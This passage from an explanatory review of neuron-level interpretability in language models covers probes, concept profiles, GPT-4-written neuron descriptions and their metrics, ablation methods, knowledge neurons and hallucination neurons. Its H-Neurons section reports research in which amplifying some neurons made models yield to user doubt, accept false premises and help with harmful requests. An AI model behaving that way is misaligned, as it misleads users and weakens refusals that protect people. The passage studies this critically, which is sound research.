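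A similar pattern appeared in comparisons with brain scans of people reading sentences. A random rotation reduced the average correlation between the best-matching coordinates and small regions of the brain's language areas by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. These correlations were tiny even before the rotation, at 0.065 and 0.071.

A single rotation optimised for all 16 tasks with labelled properties did much better, with average correlations on new examples between 0.58 and 0.78. The residual stream therefore contains directions that track these properties much more closely than its original coordinates do. However, this rotation was fitted to the labels, as a probe would be, so it doesn't show that the model computes along those directions. De Varda and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, and in all 12 models the probes' weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates with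 the original axes than after random rotations.

The small effects in the residual stream may understate the advantage of MLP neurons, which have an activation function. AlexNet's 80% drop isn't a good estimate of that advantage either. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in image networks than in language models.

### Why a good score can mislead

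A probe may find information that the model never uses, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Dalvi and colleagues' results illustrate this. The researchers ranked a translation model's units in two ways, by their usefulness to a probe and by how closely they correlated with units in separately trained models. Zeroing the top 50 units in the second ranking lowered the model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15–20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Zeroing the units that best predicted parts of speech did some damage, but less than zeroing those at the top of the second ranking, so translation didn't depend most on the part-of-speech units.

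Testing a ranking of neurons with another probe is also unreliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes for parts of speech on small sets of BERT's neurons. Accuracy was 92% with 100 neurons chosen at random, compared with 95–98% for neurons chosen by four established methods. A probe can learn the task from almost any neurons if it has enough. Methods that used a probe to choose neurons also tended to do better on this test, a bias that Antverg and Belinkov had pointed out.

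Since nobody knows the correct list of neurons for a concept, Fan and colleagues compared the lists that six methods produced. The methods included the IoU score, Dalvi and colleagues' probe, and one that subtracts a neuron's average activation without the concept from its average with it. This subtraction method agreed best with the others, with an average IoU of 0.27 between its top neurons and theirs. For lists of equal length, an IoU of 0.27 means that roughly 42% of the neurons are shared. The method that agreed least had an average IoU of 0.09, and a random choice of neurons had 0.02. Fan and colleagues report that the pairs of methods that agreed most shared more than 60% of their top neurons.

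One suggestion is to trust the neurons that several methods identify for a concept. This seems reasonable, but methods can agree because they share a bias. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, if two neurons carry the same information, a probe designed to select few neurons may pick only one, while another method picks both.

All of these methods also depend on the list of concepts. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "chequered" where human annotators had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where they had written "horizontal lines". A label is only the best match on the list, so if the concept a unit responds to is missing, the unit may look meaningless or get the name of something similar.

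### Concept profiles with a measure of noise

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to make results comparable by specifying the test text and measuring how much the results vary. The method uses generated prompts for elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" that begins a loop. There are three sets of text. Set A contains the word in that role, set B contains it in other roles, for example inside a comment, and set C is ordinary code. A program chooses the names, length and surrounding code according to how often each occurs in about 253,000 Python files.

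For each neuron, Wilam calculates

z = (activation − μ₀) / σ₀

profile = average z over set A − average z over set B

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation at similar positions in set C. If a neuron's activation averages 4 on loops and 1 on the same word elsewhere, and σ₀ is 1.5, its entry in the profile is 2. Subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself. Otherwise, a neuron that only detected "for" would look like a loop neuron.

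Wilam then generates the prompts again with different surroundings and recalculates the profile, to see how much it changes by chance. In OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons, the two profiles had a median cosine similarity of 0.986 across 188 Python elements, where 1 would mean they had the same shape. As a control, Wilam shuffled the labels of sets A and B for 31 elements. The real profile was always at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

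Ordinary probes were much less informative in this experiment. They separated sets A and B with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at every stage of training that Wilam tested, so they showed little about how the model changed. Even in an untrained network, probes on the MLP neurons had a median accuracy of 80%.

The profiles do differ, for example between two uses of the same keyword. Python uses "for" in loops and in comprehensions, which are a compact way to build lists. Wilam took the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for each use, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. They would share 5% by chance, while sets taken from two groups of prompts for the same use shared 87%. Wilam also switched off such sets for 16 elements. For 14 of them, this made the model's predictions worse than switching off random neurons did, so at least some of the neurons affect the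 output.

The profile still depends on the choice of prompts. Changing the mix of surrounding code shifted the profile a median of 2.3 times as much as generating the prompts again. For eight elements, including loops, the surrounding code also differed between sets A and B more than Wilam had intended. Because the cutoff is always 5%, every element gets 7,373 neurons, however few it needs. The same neurons often appear in the sets for many elements, so appearing in a set is no evidence that a neuron has one main function.

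### Salient and selective units

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure more directly whether a unit specialises in one concept. They define two scores:

saliency(i, c) = normalised mutual information between unit i's activation and concept c

selectivity(i, c) = saliency(i, c) / (sum of unit i's saliency over all concepts)

If a unit has a saliency of 0.3 for one concept and 0.1 for each of two others, its selectivity for the first is 0.6. If the researcher adds seven more concepts with a saliency of 0.1 each, the selectivity falls to 0.25 although the unit hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity depends on the list of concepts. To rule out chance matches, they shuffle the labels many times, count how often the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real ones, and correct for the large number of comparisons.

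The tool was tested on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records as the data and diagnosis codes as the concepts. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One of these units responded to a group of fluid and salt balance disorders, but much less to the related diagnosis of fluid loss. Sparse probes missed the most selective units, probably because sparse probing selects units by how well they predict a concept, regardless of what else they respond to.

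This share can't be compared with Cammarata's 70% for GPT-2 XL, because the units were coordinates of TabPFN's internal vectors, not MLP neurons in a language model, and they had to pass a strict statistical test on a fixed list of diagnoses. A unit that tracked only a patient's age would probably look unselective on this test, because many diagnoses become more common with age.

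## Descriptions of neurons written and scored by language models

A person can read a neuron's top examples and write down what they have in common, but doing this for every neuron in a model would take too long. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, the pace of an expert annotator in a later project, describing GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would take more than 18,000 hours. In May 2023 OpenAI published a method that had GPT-4 write the descriptions instead, though most neurons scored very badly. According to OpenAI's list of contributions, the idea came from Nick Cammarata, who now argues that most neurons have one main function.

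### How GPT-4 describes and scores a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the first step, in which OpenAI generated the descriptions. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these with one token per line and the neuron's activation next to it, rescaled from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short description, such as "color-related words".

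In the second step, another run of GPT-4, called the simulator, received the description and new excerpts, but not the activations. For each token, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it assigned 50% to 8 and 50% to 10, the prediction was 9.

The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

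r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √[ Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (s_i − s̄)² ]

Here a_i is the neuron's activation at token i, s_i is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron responds mainly to "blue", and the text is "red wine and blue cheese":

| | red | wine | and | blue | cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word 'blue'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
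| Predicted from "words for colours" | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The real activations average 2 and differ from that average by −1, −2, −2, 7 and −2. The first set of predictions also averages 2, with differences of −2, −2, −2, 7 and −1. The products of the paired differences add up to 61, and the squares of each set of differences add up to 62, so the score is 61/√(62 × 62), or 0.98. The same calculation gives 50/√(62 × 86), or 0.68, for "words for colours". This broader description scores lower only because the text happens to contain "red".

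Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so halving every prediction would not change the score.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore mainly reported "top-and-random" scores, which use five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones.

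OpenAI also had a stricter measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL is running and checks how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than knowing the neuron's average. This measure takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, in case GPT-4 was writing text that helped the simulator but meant little to a human reader.

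### The results for GPT-2 XL

The average score was 0.151. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. It found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but most of these were not very interesting. In later counts, the number was about 1,700, or 0.6% of the model's neurons.

The often-quoted figure of 1.7% is the share of neurons with a top-and-random score above 0.7, or about 5,200 neurons. Readers can easily confuse it with the 1,700 neurons that reached the higher threshold of 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht's summary gives a consistent figure, with about 1.5% of neurons scoring above 0.718.

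Both numbers cover only the neurons whose activations GPT-4 predicted well from one short description written by a separate run of GPT-4. They don't measure the share of neurons that have a meaning, so the 1.7% can't be compared directly with the share of about 70% from Cammarata's 2026 re-examination of the same model.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. They improved when OpenAI used a more capable model to write the descriptions. They also improved when GPT-4 was asked to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Training models with a different activation function also raised scores.

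OpenAI later discovered that it had computed the activations with a slightly different version of GELU from the one GPT-2 uses. The median error in GPT-2 small was 0.009, according to the project's notes as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, so the difference is unlikely to have affected the overall results much.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons. They chose these at random from the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, whose descriptions should have been the most reliable.

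Huang and colleagues' observational test treats a description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fired when it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched each description and put them into sentences. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To find firings that the description didn't cover, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each piece of text matched.

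The neurons fired on 64% of the text that their descriptions covered, but the descriptions covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall because they are evaluating the description's predictions. The terms were reversed in the earlier example of the place-name neuron, where the neuron was evaluated as a detector of a concept. The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

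A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

These rates may somewhat overstate the errors that matter in practice. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, and a GELU neuron often outputs small positive numbers, so some of the firings that didn't match the description may have been too weak to matter. This doesn't account for the other kind of error, in which a neuron doesn't fire on text that matches its description. A neuron with an activation of zero or less on "Thursday" doesn't respond to every day of the week.

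A description with a score of 0.8 can be wrong often because the excerpts used for scoring may not reveal its errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in those excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description can get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

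The descriptions are vague, which makes them harder to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include mozzarella. Another reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations, but a program that checks for food items would also need some definition of food.

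In their other test, Huang and colleagues changed the activations of neurons. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They designed similar tasks, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres, for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. These concepts appear in 27% of the descriptions.

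They never found a task in which replacing a single neuron's activation produced the expected change, so they replaced activations in groups, starting with the neurons whose descriptions scored highest for the concept. On most tasks, choosing neurons by these scores worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations best separated the relevant words from the rest of the text. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

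The failure with single neurons is weak evidence against the descriptions. A neuron could be one of hundreds that represent a year, and changing it might shift the probabilities slightly without changing the answer. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the same layers contained neurons that mattered for the task and the descriptions were little help in finding them. However, the most successful ranking had the advantage of using the neurons' activations on the test sentences.

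### Checking the metrics

If a wrong description can get a high score, the scoring method needs testing too. In 2025, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues at UC San Diego described many methods of evaluating neuron descriptions in one mathematical framework. Each method compares a neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels that mark where the described concept is present. The methods differ in which inputs they use and in the formula for the comparison.

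The framework includes two sanity checks. One removes half of the concept's labels at random, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. Both changes make the labels much worse, so the score of a neuron that matched the original labels should clearly fall. Many common metrics fail at least one check.

An artificial example shows why. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and these are exactly the tokens labelled with the concept:

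| Metric | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled tokens on which the neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of firings on labelled tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two metrics is unaffected by one of the changes, and accuracy barely changes in either case. F1 and correlation fall in both cases, but the correlation here is computed over all the text. With OpenAI's ten excerpts, extra labels for a rare concept would usually fall outside the sample and leave the score unchanged, as in the example of "2000" and "2001".

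Some other methods have a similar blind spot. Atkinson and Feucht describe one from Microsoft Research called SASC, in which a language model writes new text to match a description. The score is how many standard deviations higher the neuron's activation is on that text than on unrelated text. SASC would catch the "Thursday" error, because the generated text would mention different days. It would probably miss the firing in the sentence about Philadelphia, since nothing prompts the language model to write about that city. In a test on artificial text modules with known meanings, SASC recovered 88% of the meanings.

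Human judgement has its own problems. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations typically use only the inputs with the highest activations, so participants can't see what else a neuron responds to. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the researchers rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them. They gave GPT-4's descriptions about 4.4 out of 5 for neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, but the average simulation score for neurons chosen in the same way was 0.23, this time with GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

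A good metric also needs a baseline, because descriptions of units in a transformer with random weights sometimes score surprisingly well.

### Training models to write descriptions

Later projects kept OpenAI's basic method and tried to improve the models that carry it out. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because Llama's neurons are gated, it described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activated negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as mentions of Portland and Puget Sound, and positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

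Choi and colleagues made three main changes to OpenAI's method. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, top examples with the active tokens in brackets, which worked better than OpenAI's long lists of numbers. The model wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each pole, and the researchers used a simulator to pick the one that best predicted the activations. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions from 2,000 neurons so that it would write better candidates, and chose the best of 25 for the final database. They also replaced the large general-purpose simulator with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained specifically to predict activations.

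The metric was again the correlation between predicted and real activations. On 100 random neurons, the machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The machine-written ones scored higher on 75 of the neurons.

The result doesn't quite show that the machine understood neurons better than the expert. The machine had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar model, so it may have worked better with descriptions in that style. When Choi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B without special training as the simulator, the machine's lead shrank, with its average falling to 0.38 and the expert's to 0.34.

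OpenAI's 2023 score of 0.151 and Transluce's 2024 score of 0.61 can't be compared directly, because the projects studied different models with different simulators. Four-fifths of Transluce's scoring excerpts were also top examples, compared with half of OpenAI's. Choi and colleagues warn that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's behaviour at lower activations. While using the database, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

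The clearest gain was lower cost, at about $0.046 to describe and score a neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. Researchers also use the method on the units of sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million such units in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

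### Several descriptions per neuron

A single description will fail if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore write a separate description for each meaning they find. GPT-4o first lists everything the neuron's top examples might have in common and splits the list into single conditions, such as "the symbol '#' in a comment". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each chosen condition for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round and using the scores of earlier versions to guide new ones.

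Liu and colleagues also score descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activations, using a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B as the simulator. They tested four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In layer 5, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508 in Llama and from 0.489 to 0.589 in Qwen.

This gain comes from the rewriting alone, because the comparison version used the same groups of meanings. It doesn't measure the benefit of giving a neuron several descriptions instead of one, which is the more important question here.

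Liu and colleagues found that neurons had an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings, depending on the model and layer. This does not necessarily contradict the view that most neurons have one main function, because they studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may well respond to a wider range of things than a typical neuron. The number of meanings also depends on how finely GPT-4o and the clustering algorithm divide them.

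One neuron in Llama fired on strings such as "RealEstate", "americanstandard" and "homedepot". NeuronScope gave it three meanings: distinctive parts of domain names, brand names made by joining words, and programming terms written without spaces. All three could reasonably be described as words run together. Another neuron's three meanings were the town of Rolla, towns known for a particular institution, and towns in general, but the first two are narrower versions of the third. Neither example shows a neuron responding to unrelated things. A better test would be whether several descriptions predict a neuron's activations on new text better than the best single description, with some penalty for the extra length.

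### What a low score can mean

The simplest explanation for a low score is a bad description. Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions for one neuron pole in Llama's last layer. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. With only the first of these, the neuron would have looked meaningless. The prompt can also affect the score. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, Lee and colleagues raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 by showing it ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words. The change made no significant difference for GPT-4.

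A low score can also result from a poor simulator. Changing only the simulator cut the average score for Transluce's descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, so a large part of a score can depend on how well the simulator predicts activations from a description.

A correct description can get a low score even with a competent simulator, because the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a neuron fires on three of five tokens, with activations of 2, 10 and 1. The description names exactly those three tokens, and the simulator predicts 9 for each and 0 for the others. The correlation is only 0.56, because the description leaves out why one activation is so much stronger than the rest. The largest activations affect the correlation most, so a description of the few strongest examples can outscore one that is right about the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

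Finally, the neuron may not have a short description. It might respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing for which people have no word. OpenAI's best evidence for this came from directions that combine many neurons in a layer. OpenAI started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the predictions based on that description, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some units in that layer well.

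But the procedure adjusted the directions to fit GPT-4's descriptions, and nobody can adjust a neuron this way without changing the model. The result shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but not that the model uses them or that its neurons have no clear meaning.

Artificial neurons offer a more direct way to separate these explanations. OpenAI created 19 "neuron puzzles", which are made-up activation patterns with a known meaning. Because each puzzle has a correct short description, a wrong answer from GPT-4 must be due to GPT-4 or the examples it received. If the simulator makes poor predictions from the correct description, the problem is in the simulator or the metric. For a real neuron, nobody has the correct answer, so a low score alone can't show whether the neuron lacks a short description or the method failed.

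## Switching neurons off and amplifying them

Researchers test whether a neuron affects a model's output by changing the neuron's activation while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unaltered run.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 at the end of "The capital of Texas is" and 0.5 at the end of "The capital of Ohio is", and averages 1 over ordinary text. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the model's score for "Austin". The usual interventions then have these effects on the Texas prompt:

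| Intervention | New activation | Change in the score for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.2 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | −0.8 |
| Patching in the value from the Ohio prompt | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Doubling | 6 | +1.2 |

Zero ablation removes everything the neuron adds. This can mislead if the neuron's activation is rarely near zero. The later layers then receive a residual vector unlike those they normally process, and the output may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation avoids this by keeping the neuron's average contribution and removing only what is particular to the input. Patching tests whether the neuron carries the difference between two prompts, here between Texas and Ohio. Huang and colleagues used patching to try to change GPT-2 XL's answers about years, one neuron at a time.

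Amplification tests whether a higher activation produces more of a behaviour. Multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, so this method can't show what a silent neuron would do if it fired. In a gated neuron, doubling a negative activation makes it more negative, so amplification strengthens the effect of whichever sign the activation already has.

Any measured effect needs a comparison. Silencing a very active neuron disturbs the model more than silencing one whose activation is close to zero. Randomly chosen neurons are often close to zero, so having a larger effect than they do is weak evidence that a neuron matters for a behaviour. Random neurons from the same layers with similar activity are a fairer control. Researchers should also test the model on unrelated tasks, because an intervention that damages the model in general will also damage the behaviour they are studying.

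### Necessity, sufficiency and backup units

Suppose a model answers "Austin" whenever its neurons' combined push towards that answer is at least 2. A neuron is necessary on a prompt if removing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if forcing it to fire produces the answer "Austin" on a prompt where the model would otherwise answer differently.

If two neurons each push with a strength of 1, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. If each pushes with a strength of 3, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who ablated them one at a time would see no change in the answer and might conclude that neither neuron mattered.

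A backup unit is harder to detect because it is silent in the undisturbed run. Suppose neuron A pushes with strength a, and neuron B, in a later layer, pushes with strength

b = max(0, 3 − a)

Normally a is 3, so b is 0 and the total comes entirely from A. If a researcher ablates A, b rises to 3 and the total stays the same. A then looks irrelevant even though it produced the original answer. Ablating both neurons removes the answer, which shows that at least one of them is needed. To measure A's own contribution, the researcher can ablate A while patching in b's value from the undisturbed run, which is 0. The total then falls from 3 to 0.

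A large effect from ablation is therefore better evidence than no effect.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known experiments of this kind concern facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked among BERT's 36,864 neurons for those it uses to recall facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model sentences with the answer left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

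Dai and colleagues scored the neurons with integrated gradients, using an activation of zero as the baseline and the probability of the right answer as the output. When only one neuron varies, the score approximates a simple difference:

score = P(Dublin) − P(Dublin, with the neuron's activation set to zero)

For each sentence, the researchers kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. Then they compared sentences that worded the same fact differently and discarded any neuron that didn't appear for most of them, because it was probably responding to the wording. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

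Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. As a control, Dai and colleagues chose neurons by their activation instead of their attribution score. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%, which shows that a neuron can be very active without mattering much to the answer.

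The suppression result is less impressive than it looks. As the formula shows, the method selects neurons because setting them to zero lowers the probability of the correct answer, so a fall was almost guaranteed. The doubling result is more informative because the selection never raised a neuron above its normal activation. A test on text from the web is also more informative. With the answer hidden, the knowledge neurons' activations averaged 0.485 on text that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, or the equivalent pair for another fact, but only 0.019 on text that mentioned just the first of the pair. The Dublin neurons fired strongly on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and hardly at all on a sentence about enjoying Dublin as a visitor.

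Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, dispute that such neurons store knowledge. They applied the same method to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and the ungrammatical "that horses". In BERT, it identified one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the words' probabilities. Because a method meant to find facts had found grammatical number just as easily, Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers contain "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts.

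They also found that suppressing knowledge neurons seldom changed the model's answer. If the probability of "Dublin" is 60%, a relative fall of 29% leaves it at about 43%, which may still be the highest of any word.

Their strictest tests check whether an edited fact behaves like knowledge. If an edit changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit changes what a dentist does about a toothache, the change should also apply to tooth pain. Niu and colleagues report that edits with ROME, a related method that changes an MLP layer's weights, fail both tests. An earlier evaluation by Yao and colleagues found that edits carried over to rephrased sentences about 90% of the time, but only about 50% to questions that required a further inference. For example, after an edit changes where someone studied to Harvard,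 the model should also say that he studied in Boston.

These failures are good evidence that the edits change something narrower than a belief. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the neurons help recall facts, because a model might store the two directions of a fact separately, so that editing one leaves the other intact. Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge", which Niu and colleagues reserve for information that stays consistent across different expressions. Both sides can accept that a few neurons make "Dublin" more likely after certain prompts.

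Locating a fact is also a poor guide to changing it. The work that introduced ROME used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layers that mattered most for recall. Niu and colleagues cite later work by Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that these locations don't predict where editing works best. An edit only has to write a new answer into the residual stream, and a layer that played no part in recalling the old answer may be able to do that. A successful edit at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was there.

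### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have a clear effect unrelated to any topic. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium that makes the model less certain. In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues further studied such confidence-regulating neurons, which work through the final normalisation.

Suppose, for example, that the final residual vector is (4, 3, 0) and the model rescales every final vector to length 5. The first coordinate is the score for "Austin", the second is the score for "Dallas", and no token's score depends on the third. This vector already has length 5, so the scores stay at 4 and 3, and if these are the only options, "Austin" has a 73% probability. Now suppose a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate. The new vector, (4, 3, 12), has length 13, and rescaling it shrinks the scores to 1.54 and 1.15. "Austin" is still ahead, but its probability falls to about 60%.

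A researcher can confirm this explanation by ablating the neuron twice, once as usual and once with the rescaling factor fixed at its value from the undisturbed run. In the example, the ordinary ablation restores the 73%, while the second has no effect on the probabilities, so the neuron's entire influence on them goes through the normalisation.

Like a positional neuron, a neuron of this kind could have top examples with nothing in common, even though it has a single, fairly simple function.

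### Hallucination neurons and their substitutes

Language models often give plausible but false answers, known as hallucinations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when this will happen. To find them, they asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For every neuron, they measured its share of its layer's output while the model was writing the answer:

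share = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's whole output

They then trained a sparse probe to predict from these shares whether an answer was false. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights in the probe. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe was 83.6% accurate on trivia questions, compared with 65.2% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, the figures were 95.9% and 58.2%. Results on these questions were less consistent in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neuron probe was 43.1% accurate, worse than the 50.6% for random neurons.

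Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. In all six models they studied, higher factors generally made the model more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

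The four tests make this reading more plausible than evidence from hallucination alone would. However, Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for detection but not for the interventions. Tripling activations might disrupt a model enough to make it give wrong answers in place of correct ones, and perhaps to weaken its trained refusal of harmful requests, even if no neuron represents compliance. They also didn't measure general ability on a broad set of tasks, although they chose the H-Neurons partly so that suppressing them would preserve performance on trivia questions. They acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to reduce hallucinations while keeping the model helpful.

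Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two small models with stricter rules for labelling answers. Detection worked again, but the interventions had much smaller effects. Setting nine H-Neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, setting seven to zero lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues report that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce these effects, though they didn't match the random neurons to the H-Neurons for activity.

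The drop in accuracy is puzzling because, if the neurons cause false answers, removing them should not make a model less accurate. One possible explanation is that the scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a model that admitted ignorance more often would score lower. Another is that the intervention slightly damaged the model. Amplifying the neurons twofold also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% and 46.7%. Cavus and colleagues didn't test general ability and say they can't rule out damage.

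They also found possible substitutes for most of the H-Neurons selected in Gemma. Of the 22 selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out, so the probe's choice was partly arbitrary. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The correlations are a good reason not to treat the selected neurons as the place where hallucination happens, though they don't prove that the other neurons act as backups.

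### Neurons for programming languages

Programming languages offer a clearer test because a computer can check whether generated code works. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) first used LAPE, a score based on how unevenly a neuron fires across languages, which Tang and colleagues had used to find neurons for natural languages. Yin and colleagues set the neurons it selected in Llama-3.1-8B to zero and measured how often at least one of three attempts at a programming problem passed every check.

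The results did not match the neurons' labels. The model became slightly better at Java without its "Java neurons" and better at JavaScript without its "JavaScript neurons". Removing the Python neurons reduced its success by 7.7% in Python but by 36.4% in JavaScript.

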